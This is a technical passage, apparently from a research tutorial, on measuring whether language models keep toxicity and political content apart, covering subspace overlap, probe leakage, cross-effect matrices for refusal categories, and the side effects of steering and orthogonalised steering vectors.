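A researcher can compare the subspace with the rest of the activation by measuring how accurately each predicts toxicity, then dividing each one's improvement over guessing by that of the whole activation. The whole activation improves on guessing by 42 percentage points. The toxicity subspace improves on it by 40 points, or 95% as much, and the rest of the activation by 12 points, or 29% as much. The subspace captures toxicity well, but removing it would still leave some information about toxicity in the activation.

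The toxicity subspace contains little information about politics. Using only that subspace, the error on politics is 46%, so the accuracy is 54%. This is 4 points above the 50% expected from guessing, or 9% of the 46 points gained with the full representation. Removing the subspace lowers the accuracy on politics from 96% to 95%. With 1,000 test texts, chance alone could move an accuracy near 50% by about three points in either direction, so the 4-point gain is only weak evidence of political information in the subspace, and the one-point loss may not be real.

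The political subspace is less specific to its topic. A probe can predict toxicity from it with 71% accuracy, which is 21 points above chance and halfway to the 92% achieved with the full activation. Removing the subspace lowers accuracy by only 6 points, from 92% to 86%, because the rest of the activation contains much of the same information.

Before concluding that the model mixes politics with toxicity, the researcher should check how much of the 71% comes from the size of the subspace. If random ten-dimensional subspaces give 60% on average, size could account for 10 of the 21 points above chance, leaving 11 to explain.

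Next, the researcher tests the probe separately on political and non-political texts. It is right for 84% of the political texts and 58% of the non-political ones, so the political subspace seems to contain something specific to political abuse, such as the extra component suggested earlier, and not toxicity in general. If the accuracy fell to about 60% when the researcher repeated the test with only general insults, words like "fascist" would be the likely source.

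The same 71% would mean much less if the texts were unbalanced. In the earlier example, where 60% of toxic texts and 20% of civil ones were political, labeling every political text "toxic" and every other text "civil" would be right 70% of the time.

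## Measuring off-target shifts by intervening

To find out whether editing a model's toxicity direction changes how it handles politics, a researcher has to make the edit, run the rest of the model, and measure the result. The angle between the toxicity and political directions predicts part of the change.

### What the angle predicts

Suppose a researcher adds *α* times a toxicity vector *v* to an activation *h* and reads politics along a direction *w*. If *v* and *w* have length one, the political reading changes by

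*w* · (*h* + *αv*) − *w* · *h* = *α*(*v* · *w*),

which is the first section's rule, the push times the cosine. With *α* = 8 and a cosine of 0.25, the toxicity reading rises by 8 and the political reading by 2. Whether 2 is a large shift depends on how much political readings normally vary. If political texts score 4 higher than non-political ones on average, the edit moves a text halfway from one group to the other. If the gap is 40, the edit hardly matters.

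Removing a direction has a less uniform effect than adding one. Taking *v* out of *h* changes the political reading by −(*v* · *h*)(*v* · *w*), which depends on the text. With the same cosine, the political reading falls by 2 for a text with a toxicity reading of 8 and rises by 1 for a text with a toxicity reading of −4. The average change over many texts could therefore be close to zero even if most of their political readings changed, so it helps to report the size of the changes as well as their average.

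*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) builds a steering method on the same quantity. It defines collateral change along a non-target direction *f* as *f* · (*x* − *h*), where *x* is the steered activation. The method fixes how closely *x* must align with the target direction, then chooses *x* to minimize collateral change. It also keeps the activation's length the same, which matters because of effects that appear only in later layers.

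### Why later layers can break the prediction

The formula is exact at the layer where the researcher makes the edit, but later layers are not linear. Transformer layers usually rescale an activation to a standard length before using it. Suppose an activation has length 10 and a political reading of 3, and a researcher adds a push of 8 at right angles to both the activation and the political direction. The predicted political shift is zero, but the activation now has length √(10² + 8²) ≈ 12.8, so rescaling it to 10 shrinks the political reading to 2.3. A strong enough push in any direction shrinks the other readings in the same way.

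Neurons can also amplify a small shift or block it. If a neuron fires only when its input is above zero, raising the input from −3 to −1 does nothing, while raising it from −1 to 1 switches the neuron on. The neuron's output may then shift activations along the political direction. Attention can copy the change to other tokens, where the researcher may not be measuring it.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, observed such downstream effects between two orthogonal directions related to refusal. They ran Gemma 2 2B on 128 prompts with one direction removed and measured the cosine between the last token's activation and the other direction at every layer. In the later layers, the cosine moved away from its normal value. The same happened when they removed the second direction and measured the cosine with the first.

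They therefore proposed a stricter standard, *representational independence*. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the activation's cosine with the other unchanged at every layer studied. The standard can be met, since they also found pairs of directions that barely affected each other.

Toxicity and politics could look separate when measured by the angle between their directions, even if intervening on one shifts the other. In an example from the first section, removing toxicity lowered the model's political output because later layers mixed the two coordinates. Tracking the political direction through those layers would reveal this mixing. The experiment doesn't show how often it happens, because two directions for the same behaviour probably interact more than directions for different concepts.

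Removing the toxicity component can also raise the political cosine without changing the political reading, because it shortens the activation. For example, if an activation of length 10 has a toxicity component of 6, removing that component leaves a length of 8. If the political reading stays at 3, its cosine rises from 0.3 to 0.375. Reporting the reading alongside the cosine avoids mistaking this rise for a political shift.

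### The cross-effect matrix

A *cross-effect matrix* records how every concept changes when a researcher edits each one in turn. Each row corresponds to an edited concept, and each column to a measured concept. The diagonal entries are self-effects, such as the change in toxicity after an edit to toxicity. The off-diagonal entries are collateral effects, such as the change in political content after the same edit.

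A toxicity score between 0 and 1 can't be compared directly with a count of political words, so the columns need comparable units. One option is to divide each change by the standard deviation of that measure on unedited outputs. Suppose an edit to toxicity lowers toxicity by 1.5 standard deviations and political content by 0.3. The collateral effect is a fifth of the self-effect. If an edit to politics changes political content by 1.2 standard deviations and toxicity by 0.06, the collateral effect is a twentieth of the self-effect.

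Repeating the measurements with random subspaces of equal rank shows how much disturbance any edit of that size causes. When the intervention adds a vector, the random vectors should match its length. As with overlap, this baseline is easy to exceed, so editing an unrelated concept gives a more useful comparison.

Measuring a large matrix takes many model responses. For the 67 behaviours mentioned earlier, Ong and colleagues generated about 128,000 responses per model and scored each one on every behaviour. They estimated how much each score changed per unit of steering, divided that slope by its standard error, and set the entry to zero if the result wasn't statistically significant. They also multiplied each slope by the range of steering strengths the model could tolerate for that behaviour, since this range varies between behaviours. Two versions of the matrix built from separate prompts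 had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, depending on the model. Side effects are therefore fairly reproducible overall, though a single small entry may not be. Toxicity, political topic and political leaning would need only a three-by-three matrix, so a researcher could use many more prompts per entry.

### Cross-effects between kinds of refused request

Sharma and colleagues measured such a matrix for the five categories of refused request whose overlaps appeared earlier. They estimated a two-dimensional subspace for each category, removed it from the activations, and recorded how much the decision margin changed on held-out requests from all five categories. An increase of 4 in this margin multiplies the odds of "REFUSE" over "COMPLY" by about 55.

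The table gives the average size of the changes over the last 12 layers of three models, whatever their direction.

| Model | Same category | Other categories, average | Most affected other category | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 4.61 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 5.11 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 3.20 | 0.021 |

Removing a category's subspace affected that category 147 to 319 times as much as removing a random subspace did, so the subspaces clearly matter to the model's decision. But the removal typically affected at least one other category just as much. Three larger models, with 24 to 70 billion parameters, also showed strong effects across categories.

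Making the edit weaker or smaller didn't solve the problem. Removing only a quarter of the deceptive subspace's component in Gemma reduced the self-effect from 3.26 to 0.27 and the largest collateral effect from 3.33 to 0.47. In the same model, using one direction per category gave an average self-effect of 2.1 and a collateral effect of 1.2. Using two directions raised these to 4.3 and 3.8. Adding a third raised the collateral effect to 5.1, while the self-effect was slightly lower at 4.2.

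The full matrix for Gemma, measured at the eighth layer from the output, suggests a simple reason for the poor selectivity. Positive numbers mean the model became more likely to refuse.

| Subspace removed | Harmful | Copyright | Deceptive | Sexual | Against policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | −0.47 | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.21 |
| Copyright | +2.85 | +3.84 | +3.12 | +3.19 | +3.44 |
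| Deceptive | −6.99 | −7.25 | −7.86 | −7.55 | −7.86 |
| Sexual | +1.31 | +0.31 | +1.03 | +0.98 | +0.70 |
| Against policy | −6.71 | −8.73 | −7.82 | −7.78 | −8.17 |

The numbers within each row are similar. Every column uses the same readout, the choice between "REFUSE" and "COMPLY", so an edit that makes the model more or less likely to refuse in general will change all five. The matrix therefore mostly shows how strongly each subspace affects one shared decision, and is much weaker evidence about whether the model represents the categories separately.

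This also changes how to interpret the asymmetry that Sharma and colleagues emphasise. Removing the against-policy subspace lowered the margin for harmful requests by 6.71, while removing the harmful subspace lowered the margin for against-policy requests by only 0.21, a ratio of 32 to 1. But removing the harmful subspace had little effect even on its own category. As a share of each subspace's effect on its own category, the off-target effects are 82% and 45% respectively, a ratio of less than 2 to 1. Most of the asymmetry arises because removing the against-policy subspace had a much larger effect on both categories.

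A matrix for toxicity and politics should have a separate readout for each concept. For example, a classifier could score how abusive the model's text is, and a second test could measure which political positions the model supports. Refusals need their own column, because an edit that makes a chat model decline more questions would otherwise look like a change in its politics.

### Overlap and decision coupling

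If shared directions cause collateral effects, pairs of categories with more overlap should affect each other more. Sharma and colleagues found only a weak tendency of this kind. The correlation between overlap and the size of the effect was 0.43 in Llama-3-8B, 0.21 in Mistral-7B and 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B, so overlap accounts for between 3% and 18% of the variation. In the larger models, it was about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B, while Mistral-Small-24B followed a different pattern. Each of the first three correlations uses 240 points, but these are the same 20 ordered pairs of categories measured at 12 successive layers, so the correlations are less certain than they would be with 240 independent points.

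The paper illustrates the tendency with two pairs from Gemma. Deceptive and sexually explicit requests had an overlap of 0.69 and a cross-effect of 7.55, while harmful and copyright-infringing requests had an overlap of 0.20 and a cross-effect of 0.23. But in the reverse direction the effects were 1.03 and 2.85, so the pair with less overlap had the larger effect.

Two of the paper's other categories, hate and disinformation, are closer to toxicity and politics. The table shows their overlaps alongside the effects of removing each subspace.

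| Model | Overlap | Hate removed: change for hate | Hate removed: change for disinformation | Disinformation removed: change for disinformation | Disinformation removed: change for hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | +0.69 | +0.77 | +0.56 | +0.59 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | −1.65 | −1.59 | −0.68 | −0.73 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.44 | −2.74 | −2.59 | −1.26 | −1.41 |

In every model, removing either subspace changed the other category about as much as its own, regardless of overlap. Besides the shared readout, a mismatch in the method may explain this. The researchers removed the directions most closely tied to the refusal decision before measuring overlap, but used the original subspaces, which included those directions, for the interventions. The overlap scores therefore leave out what may be the main way that removing one category's subspace affects the other category. Comparing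 the exact subspaces that an edit will remove would be a better way to predict its effect.

Sharma and colleagues attribute the varying size of the effects to *decision coupling*, which is how closely a category's subspace aligns with the directions that track the model's decision. They measure it by the angle between the two, and a smaller angle means stronger coupling. In their account, an edit to one category can spread to others whose subspaces overlap with it, and it changes the output more when coupling is stronger. They found large cross-effects mainly where overlap was high and the angle was small.

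The angle is an unreliable measure, though the idea behind it is sensible. In Mistral-7B, deceptive requests had the smallest angle to the decision directions, 35°, but removing their subspace changed their own margin by only 0.57. Sexually explicit requests had an angle of 56°, and removing their subspace changed their own margin by 17.27. In Gemma, the deceptive subspace was 75° from the decision directions but had one of the largest effects in the matrix. In several larger models, according to the appendix, bigger angles went with stronger effects.

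In the formula for removal, the effect of removing a direction depends on how closely it aligns with the decision and how far the activations extend along it. Removing a well-aligned direction has little effect if the activations barely extend along it, and the sign of the activation determines whether refusal becomes more or less likely. To estimate how much an edit to toxicity will affect political output, a researcher would therefore need the typical activation of political texts along the toxicity direction, as well as the angle between the toxicity and political directions.

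### Side effects across a wider set of tests

*SteeringSafety*, a benchmark by Siu and colleagues, gives each behaviour its own test, which avoids the problem of a single shared readout. Its main experiments steer three models to reduce hallucination, reduce bias or change refusal, then measure the effects on 18 datasets. The steering target closest to toxicity is explicit bias, measured by whether a model agrees with toxic statements about demographic groups. The tests for side effects include political views, moral judgement, sycophancy and reasoning.

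The benchmark summarises each intervention with two numbers. *Effectiveness* is the share of the possible improvement that the intervention achieves:

effectiveness = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before),

averaged over the target datasets. Raising a score from 80% to 85% is a quarter of the possible improvement, or 25%. *Entanglement* is the typical size of the changes on all the other datasets. To calculate it, Siu and colleagues square the changes, average them and take the square root. If four other scores change by 3, −4, 0 and 0 percentage points, the entanglement is √(25/4) = 2.5 points. The ratio of effectiveness to entanglement in this example is 10, and higher is better.

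The table shows the ratios for reducing bias with five methods. DIM removes the difference of means from the activations, while ACE replaces the component along it with a typical baseline value. CAA adds a difference of means estimated from multiple-choice questions. PCA and LAT instead add main directions of variation, which LAT computes from differences between random pairs of activations.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
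|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | 5.22 | 5.61 | 6.88 |
| ACE | 2.00 | 4.19 | 2.15 |
| CAA | −0.41 | 4.26 | −0.05 |
| PCA | 1.77 | 2.13 | 5.31 |
| LAT | 7.05 | 1.42 | 8.37 |

LAT had the best ratio in two models and the worst in the third, so a method that is selective in one model may not be in another. The negative ratios mean that bias got worse. Hallucination was harder to reduce selectively, and no method had a ratio above 1.76 in any of the three models.

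A high ratio can also come from an edit that does very little. Effectiveness for bias never reached 20%. A ratio of 8 could mean 16% effectiveness with 2 points of entanglement, or 4% effectiveness with half a point. Reporting effectiveness and entanglement separately is more informative than reporting only their ratio.

Methods that aim at the same behaviour can also have different side effects. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama to invent fewer facts, PCA also made it contradict the supplied text less often, while CAA made it do so more often. The vectors evidently contained different things besides their shared target. The same could be true of two toxicity vectors, so a political side effect of one wouldn't show that toxicity and politics are inseparable in the model. Steering towards other behaviours can also affect a model's safety. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*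 (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to overlap between the steering vectors and the subspace for refusal.

Reasoning was the most stable ability, with less than 2 points of entanglement in every case. The largest side effects were on social behaviours, such as sycophancy, and on a category that combines moral judgement with political views. This category includes the shifts in political answers described in the first section.

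Across the steering experiments in the standard setting, 67% of Llama's answers to the political questions and 35% of Gemma's were invalid, meaning the model wrote something other than one of the permitted choices. Siu and colleagues therefore measured the political shifts by comparing the probabilities of the permitted choices instead of reading the text. That is a reasonable way to detect a change in preference, but a user of the steered model might often have seen no clear political answer.

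The side effects depend partly on how cautiously researchers choose the edit. By default, the benchmark rejects any edit that changes the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, steering against hallucination was more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled. *Conditional steering*, which applies the edit only when a prompt's activation resembles those from the kind of text the edit is for, usually gave a better trade-off. The exception was bias, because the bias prompts were so similar to ordinary ones that the edit was applied too often. For toxicity, conditional steering might leave calm political discussion alone, but it would still affect political abuse, where the two concepts are hardest to separate.

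This benchmark doesn't provide enough data to fill in the whole matrix for toxicity and politics. It has something like a toxicity row and a political column, but Siu and colleagues didn't steer political views, so there is no measurement of how doing so affects toxicity.

### Emotion steering and political answers

Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested whether steering a model with emotion vectors changes its political answers. They used the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire on individual policies that ranks parties by how well they match the answers given. In Mistral-7B, vectors for positive emotions shifted policy answers to the left, and vectors for negative emotions shifted them to the right. The party ranking stayed essentially the same in all 84 steered conditions.

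Several answers can change without altering the order of the parties, so a researcher who looked only at their ranking would have missed the shift. For interventions on toxicity, it would be safer to measure positions on individual policies too.

The result is limited to one model. Qwen-2.5-7B gave fixed answers to 89% of the policy statements and Gemma-2-9B to 95%, so steering had little chance to show an effect in either. Fixed answers don't show that emotion and politics are separate inside those models, because steering might have changed the probabilities of the possible answers without changing which one was most likely.

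The researchers also made a vector for the contrast between duty-based and consequence-based moral reasoning. It changed Mistral's moral reasoning in the expected direction but didn't change its answers on either political test. So not every steering vector changes this model's political answers, which makes the effect of the emotion vectors more convincing.

The emotion result also matters for toxicity, because subtracting a toxicity vector that contains some negative emotion might push a model like Mistral slightly to the left, even if abuse itself has no link to political leaning. Comparing the toxicity vector with a vector for negative but civil text would help show whether negative emotion or abuse causes the shift. The effect would also need testing in English and with other questionnaires.

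### Making a steering vector orthogonal to politics

An engineer who finds that a toxicity vector also shifts politics can try removing the political part from the vector:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *w*)*w*.

The new vector is at right angles to *w*, so at the steered layer it leaves the political reading unchanged. It is also shorter than the original vector, and moving toxicity as far as before takes a longer push. If the original push had length *α* and the cosine between *v* and *w* is *c*, the new one needs length *α*/√(1 − *c*²). An original push of 8 becomes 8.3 when the cosine is 0.25, 10 at 0.6 and 18.4 at 0.9. The required push therefore grows as the concepts overlap more, and longer pushes are more likely to damage the text or cause the rescaling described above.

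Orthogonal directions also make it easier to control two concepts at once. In the first section's example with the tilted political direction, (0.6, 0.8), removing toxicity from (3, 1) left (0, 1) and lowered the political reading from 2.6 to 0.8. Moving along the political direction to restore that reading to 2.6 gives (1.08, 2.44), which raises the toxicity reading from 0 to 1.08. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) shows that with orthogonal directions, the order of the edits doesn't matter and an engineer can set each reading to any chosen value. These guarantees apply to the readings at the steered layer, not to the text the model then writes.

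*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) describes a vector that made a model use analogies but also contained some of the output direction for the word "Imagine". At high strengths, the model repeated that word endlessly. Removing the unwanted part shortened the vector by only 1–5% and stopped the repetition without weakening the intended effect. At normal strengths, the original and corrected vectors worked about equally well, so the correction was useful mainly at high strengths.

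Removing the shared component weakens steering more when that component contributes to the intended effect. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) took steering vectors averaged over a model's answers and removed a component that seemed to help the model carry out the target behaviour. Steering became consistently weaker. If a toxicity vector works partly through something it shares with politics, such as hostility towards a group, orthogonalising it could protect political content but leave more abuse.

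Correcting a toxicity vector with the wrong political direction can create a side effect. Suppose political texts differ from non-political ones along (0.6, 0.8), but only the second coordinate affects the model's political output. The original toxicity vector, (1, 0), doesn't change that coordinate. Making it orthogonal to (0.6, 0.8) turns it into (0.64, −0.48), which does change it. The engineer should therefore measure the political output before and after the correction, rather than rely on the vectors being orthogonal.

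Sharma and colleagues tested why orthogonality often fails to prevent side effects. For pairs of refusal categories, they separated the directions that the two subspaces roughly shared, with angles of up to 60°, from those private to each category. They conclude that shared directions often carry the effects from one category to the other. Their figures for deceptive and sexually explicit requests in Llama-3-8B fit this conclusion poorly. Removing the shared direction changed both margins by about 0.9, while removing the private part of the sexually explicit subspace changed both by about 2.7. Orthogonality does look insufficient here, but perhaps because separate directions affect the same decision.

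*OPIUM* (2026) tries to address these downstream effects. It adjusts a steering vector until the activations at a later layer match two references. On prompts for the target behaviour, the reference is the model with the original steering vector, and on prompts for the behaviour to protect, it can be the unedited model. An engineer could use abusive prompts for the target behaviour and political prompts for the protected one. The adjusted vector would then account for how the layers in between affect political content, whether or not the original directions were at right angles. The protection would depend on the choice of prompts, so a vector fitted to questions about taxes might still change the model's answers about immigration.

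## What each pattern of results does and does not show

Measures of overlap and leakage can disagree, and most combinations of results fit more than one explanation. Researchers therefore usually need a further check before deciding whether a model represents toxicity and political content separately.

### Reading the measures together

In the table, "high" and "low" are relative to the baselines described earlier: unrelated concepts for overlap, guessing and the whole activation for the probes, and an equally large edit to an unrelated concept for off-target shifts. Unless otherwise noted, the researcher edits toxicity and measures the effect on politics.

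| Pattern | Readings it allows | Check that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap, leakage, interference and off-target shift all low | The model keeps the concepts apart at this layer; or the edit was too weak to show side effects; or linear probes missed something | Confirm that the edit greatly changes toxicity itself; repeat the probes with a small neural network |
| High overlap that vanishes in balanced texts | The original mix of texts created the overlap; or balancing left out texts where the link is real, such as those with political slurs | Test political slurs separately; estimate the extra component for political abuse on new topics |
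| Low overlap, large off-target shift | Later layers mix the concepts; or the edit disrupts the model in general; or both outputs depend on a shared decision, such as refusal | Follow the political reading through later layers; make an equally large edit to an unrelated concept; score refusals separately |
| High overlap, small off-target shift | The model doesn't use the shared directions for politics; or the test texts barely extend along them; or the political test is insensitive | Include political insults in the test; measure the probabilities of answers as well as the answers |
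| High retention, high leakage | The model carries toxicity in several places; or the estimate missed part of a single subspace | Estimate again with LEACE and with more texts and topics |
| Low leakage, high interference | The concepts share directions; or the toxicity subspace is too large | Plot both measures against the number of directions; compare random subspaces of the same size |
| High overlap, low interference | The model also carries politics elsewhere; or the removal shortened the political directions without hiding them | Measure the leakage of the political subspace, which is high only if politics is also elsewhere |
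| Large shift from toxicity to politics, small shift in reverse | Political output depends on toxicity more than the reverse; or the toxicity edit was simply stronger | Divide each shift by the edit's effect on its own concept |

Low scores on every measure would be the best evidence that a model has factorised toxicity and political content, but a random subspace would also score low on some of them. It would have low overlap with politics, and removing it would cause little interference and only small shifts. Low leakage rules out a random subspace, because a probe could still find toxicity outside it.

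A small shift despite high overlap may mean only that the test texts contained too little toxicity to reveal a larger one. Suppose the toxicity and political directions have a cosine of 0.6, and political and non-political texts differ by 4 in their political reading. Removing the toxicity direction lowers a text's political reading by 0.6 times its toxicity reading. A calm political text with a toxicity reading of 0.5 therefore drops by only 0.3, while a political insult with a toxicity reading of 5 drops by 3, which is most of the gap between political and non-political texts.

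Gemma's subspaces for refusing hateful requests and for refusing disinformation show low overlap but large shifts. Possible causes include decision coupling and a lack of representational independence in later layers.

### Features that two concepts share

Two concepts may be linked because the model computes both from some of the same features. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* using transcoders. These are auxiliary networks that replace a layer's neurons with a long list of features, few of which are active at once. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to the score of a probe for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning or truthfulness. They built the toxicity probe from toxic sentences paired with civil rewrites on the same topic.

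In Gemma-2-2B, two features from the first layer explained much of the toxicity score. One responded to insults about people's intelligence, and the other to strong swear words and slurs. The probe therefore relied heavily on particular kinds of words even though the topics were matched, which is a good reason to balance swearing as well.

The swear-word feature also had the largest weight in predicting the sentiment probe's score. It was present in 87 of 100 film-review prompts and about equally active for positive and negative reviews, so Palit and colleagues think it marks the style of film reviews. Most reviews surely contain no swear words, so the feature probably doesn't respond only to them. Perhaps it responds to emphatic or informal language in general. It doesn't seem to represent the negative tone that one would expect toxicity and negative sentiment to share.

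The paper's four concept directions had cosines of at most 0.069 with one another after Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which subtracts from each direction its components along the previous ones. This procedure makes directions perpendicular whatever the model does, so the low cosines don't show what the original angles were. The paper nevertheless presents them as a property of the model.

Perpendicular directions can still depend on shared features. If one feature adds (1, 1) to an activation, it raises the readings along both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Shared features can also cancel in the overlap score. If *f* and *g* are perpendicular features of equal length, toxicity is *f* − *g* and politics is *f* + *g*, then the cosine between the concepts is zero even though both use the same two features. Palit and colleagues found features with such opposite effects, including two that lowered the predicted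 toxicity score and raised the predicted truthfulness score, perhaps because these features mark neutral, factual language. A feature for news writing might similarly make a text look more political and less toxic.

Whether a shared feature is a measurement error depends on what the researcher means by the concept. "That was a damn good speech" is civil, so a toxicity probe that responds to "damn" is wrong, and better texts should correct it. But a toxicity direction that excluded contempt would miss much of what people mean by abuse. Researchers can test a suspected feature by matching the toxic and civil texts on it and estimating the toxicity subspace again. If the overlap with politics falls and retention stays high on a varied set of toxic texts, the feature was incidental. If retention also falls, the feature probably belongs to the concept. The political content of a word like "commie"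 is part of the insult, so removing the overlap would change the concept under study.

One shared feature doesn't show that two concepts are heavily mixed. Truthfulness and reasoning, the pair closest in meaning, shared on average less than 7% of the features in their combined circuits. The paper gives no such figure for toxicity and sentiment, and it doesn't cover politics. A transcoder can also merge two features into one, which would make concepts appear to share more features than they do.

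### Directions that detect a concept without producing it

A direction that detects politics well may do little to make a model write about politics. Palit and colleagues found something similar for toxicity when they switched off different sets of features in Gemma. Switching off the features that mattered for the toxicity probe but not for the next token lowered the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 without ever changing the most likely next token. Switching off those that mattered only for the next token changed that token every time and left the score at 101.8. This contrast comes partly from how the sets were chosen, since each excludes the features that matter for the other measure. The text could also have diverged after the next token.

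*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) more directly compared detecting a concept with producing it. A concept's *reading vector* was the average activation for texts about it, minus the average over all concepts. Its *writing vector* was the direction that most increases the probability of the concept's name. Gangloff computed both for mathematical concepts, such as rings and metric spaces, and for 48 emotions, in two models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

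For emotions, the cosine between the two vectors averaged 0.06 in the smaller model and 0.09 in the larger one. For mathematical concepts, the medians were 0.02 and 0.01, about as expected for unrelated directions. These small differences had large effects. Gangloff ranked all tokens by how much steering raised their probability. Reading vectors for emotions put the emotion's name at a median rank between 20 and 60, depending on the model and strength. Those for technical mathematical concepts put the concept's name between about 1,500 and 29,000.

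Steering with a mathematical reading vector could also change a concept's reading more than it changed the text. For calibration, Gangloff inserted one sentence about a concept into a text, which raised the concept's reading by 0.15 standard deviations, and a language model judge detected the difference. Steering raised the reading by 0.21 standard deviations, but the judge detected almost no difference. A political probe's reading may therefore shift off-target without a visible change in the text, so researchers should report changes in the reading and changes in the text separately.

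The best reply is that these vectors depend on choices a researcher can improve. Gangloff's reading vectors did not distinguish instances of a mathematical structure from non-instances. For example, they could not be used to determine whether the integers form an abelian group. Their AUC on such questions was between 0.44 and 0.52. A different vector, computed as the mean difference between instances and non-instances at the token that names the object, reached 0.82 to 0.89. The information was therefore present in the model, but the original choice of texts and token position did not capture it. This answers only half the objection, since the paper doesn't show that the better vectors also write the concept.

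The comparison with emotions is also limited because the writing vector used just the first token of each concept's name. Only 15 of the 136 mathematical concepts had single-token names, compared with 43 of the 48 emotions. The gap remained when Gangloff kept only single-token names, but that left 15 mathematical concepts.

If steering along a political direction leaves toxicity unchanged, this is evidence that the model represents the two separately only if the steering clearly changed the political content. Steering might barely make the text more political, because many words in a political article would fit equally well in an article about something else. Political topic may be more like mathematics in this respect, while toxicity may be more like an emotion, because it affects word choice throughout a text.

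Gangloff also repeated the analysis with word counts in place of activations. Reading vectors for closely related mathematical concepts were more similar than those for distant ones, but word counts from the same texts showed the same pattern at least as well. The pattern in the reading vectors disappeared after Gangloff removed what the word counts could explain. Researchers should therefore compute the similarity of toxic and political texts from word counts too. If word counts rank pairs of concepts in the same order as the overlap scores do, the scores may reflect little more than shared vocabulary.

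### Side effects that the difference vector may not reveal

Even a good estimate of the average direction may not predict how steering affects a particular text. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation. For each text, they take the difference between the activation for the model's ordinary output and the activation for an output that expresses the target concept. They hypothesize that this difference is a sum of contributions from many concepts, whose directions need not be perpendicular.

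The difference vector forms the axis of a cylinder. Each concept's contribution has a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it. The contributions' total has to lie on the axis, so the perpendicular parts cancel. A steering vector estimated from many texts will usually point slightly away from any one text's axis, and its perpendicular part can help produce the target concept or favour competing ones. Gao and colleagues argue that a researcher can calculate the size of this perpendicular part, but can't tell from the difference vector and the steering vector whether it will help or hinder.

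The argument assumes that each concept has a fixed direction, that every point in an idealised space corresponds to one output, and that there are more concept directions than dimensions. The last assumption means that different mixes of concepts can give the same difference vector. For example, suppose a two-dimensional space has three concept directions, (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). A difference vector of (1.2, 0) could be 1.2 units of the first concept, or one unit each of the second and third.

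The theorem therefore concerns a rule that uses only the two vectors and must be right for every possible hidden mix. It doesn't rule out a rule that is usually right, or one that also uses the text's activation and the later layers. For a given model, text and edit, a researcher can run the model to see the edit's effect.

The proof also seems to have a gap. It compares mixes in which the competing concepts' sideways contributions are weaker than the target's with mixes in which they are stronger. But the hypothesis requires these contributions to cancel, so they must be equal in size. If the second concept in the example is the target, then by the paper's measure an upward push helps whenever the difference vector contains a positive amount of the target, as one would expect of a vector that leads to it. The effect is then uncertain only for someone who doesn't know the target's direction.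 That situation is realistic, but the result is weaker than the theorem states.

The experiments moderately support the hypothesis. Gao and colleagues steered models towards 100 concepts and recorded the strength at which each concept first appeared in the output. In Gemma-2B, texts with similar difference vectors did not need similar strengths (the correlation was −0.034), though noise in the measured strengths could also produce a correlation near zero. They also measured how a loss varied around each text, where a lower loss means the target output is more likely. The average loss varied by 6.05 along the axis and 0.51 around it, compared with 1.59 and 0.07 for random directions. The sideways direction seems to matter, but much less than the distance along the axis.

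The paper is about producing the target concept, so applying its findings to side effects is an inference. If they apply, subtracting one toxicity vector could make some texts more political and others less so, with an average shift near zero. A researcher should therefore also report the share of texts that moved in the opposite direction to the average.

### Vectors that bundle several effects

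A toxicity vector may combine several effects, only one of which concerns politics. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) split mean-difference vectors into parts. They matched each activation from the target texts with the most similar one from the comparison texts, subtracted one from the other, and trained a sparse autoencoder with only 16 features on the differences. They then steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with each feature's direction and had a language model describe the effect. In one Qwen layer, a vector for biomedical text split into parts for cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease.

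To compare the parts with the original vectors, the researchers steered 128 responses and had a judge name the main concept added to each. They then measured how similar these names were, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Vector | Model and layer | Whole vector | Average of its parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical text | Qwen, layer 20 | 0.205 | 0.329 |
| Biomedical text | Llama, layer 15 | 0.176 | 0.455 |
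| Unsafe text | Qwen, layer 13 | 0.504 | 0.438 |
| Unsafe text | Llama, layer 15 | 0.193 | 0.551 |

The parts usually had more consistent effects than the whole vector. The exception was the unsafe vector at layer 13 of Qwen, which was mainly about cyberattacks, so a mean-difference vector doesn't always combine several concepts. The other unsafe vectors included parts for hacking, emotional manipulation and disinformation, and some parts made the model decline requests instead.

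Disinformation is often political, so an unsafe vector's political side effect might come entirely from its disinformation part. Suppose the vector has three equally strong, perpendicular parts, and only the disinformation part is related to politics, with a cosine of 0.6. The whole vector then has a cosine of 0.35 with politics, which could look like a moderate link between politics and every part of the vector. Removing the disinformation part would reduce that cosine to zero.

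The parts are not unique, however. When Hiramatsu and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with singular value decomposition, they got parts that were about as consistent but had different meanings. At one Llama layer, the decomposition yielded one usable part, for the word "online", while the autoencoder had yielded four. The researchers call the parts independent because they have distinguishable effects on the text, not because their directions are perpendicular. Some of the improvement also came from judges keeping only directions with a clear effect. A label such as "disinformation" is therefore best treated as a hypothesis, which can be tested by removing that part and measuring the political shift again.

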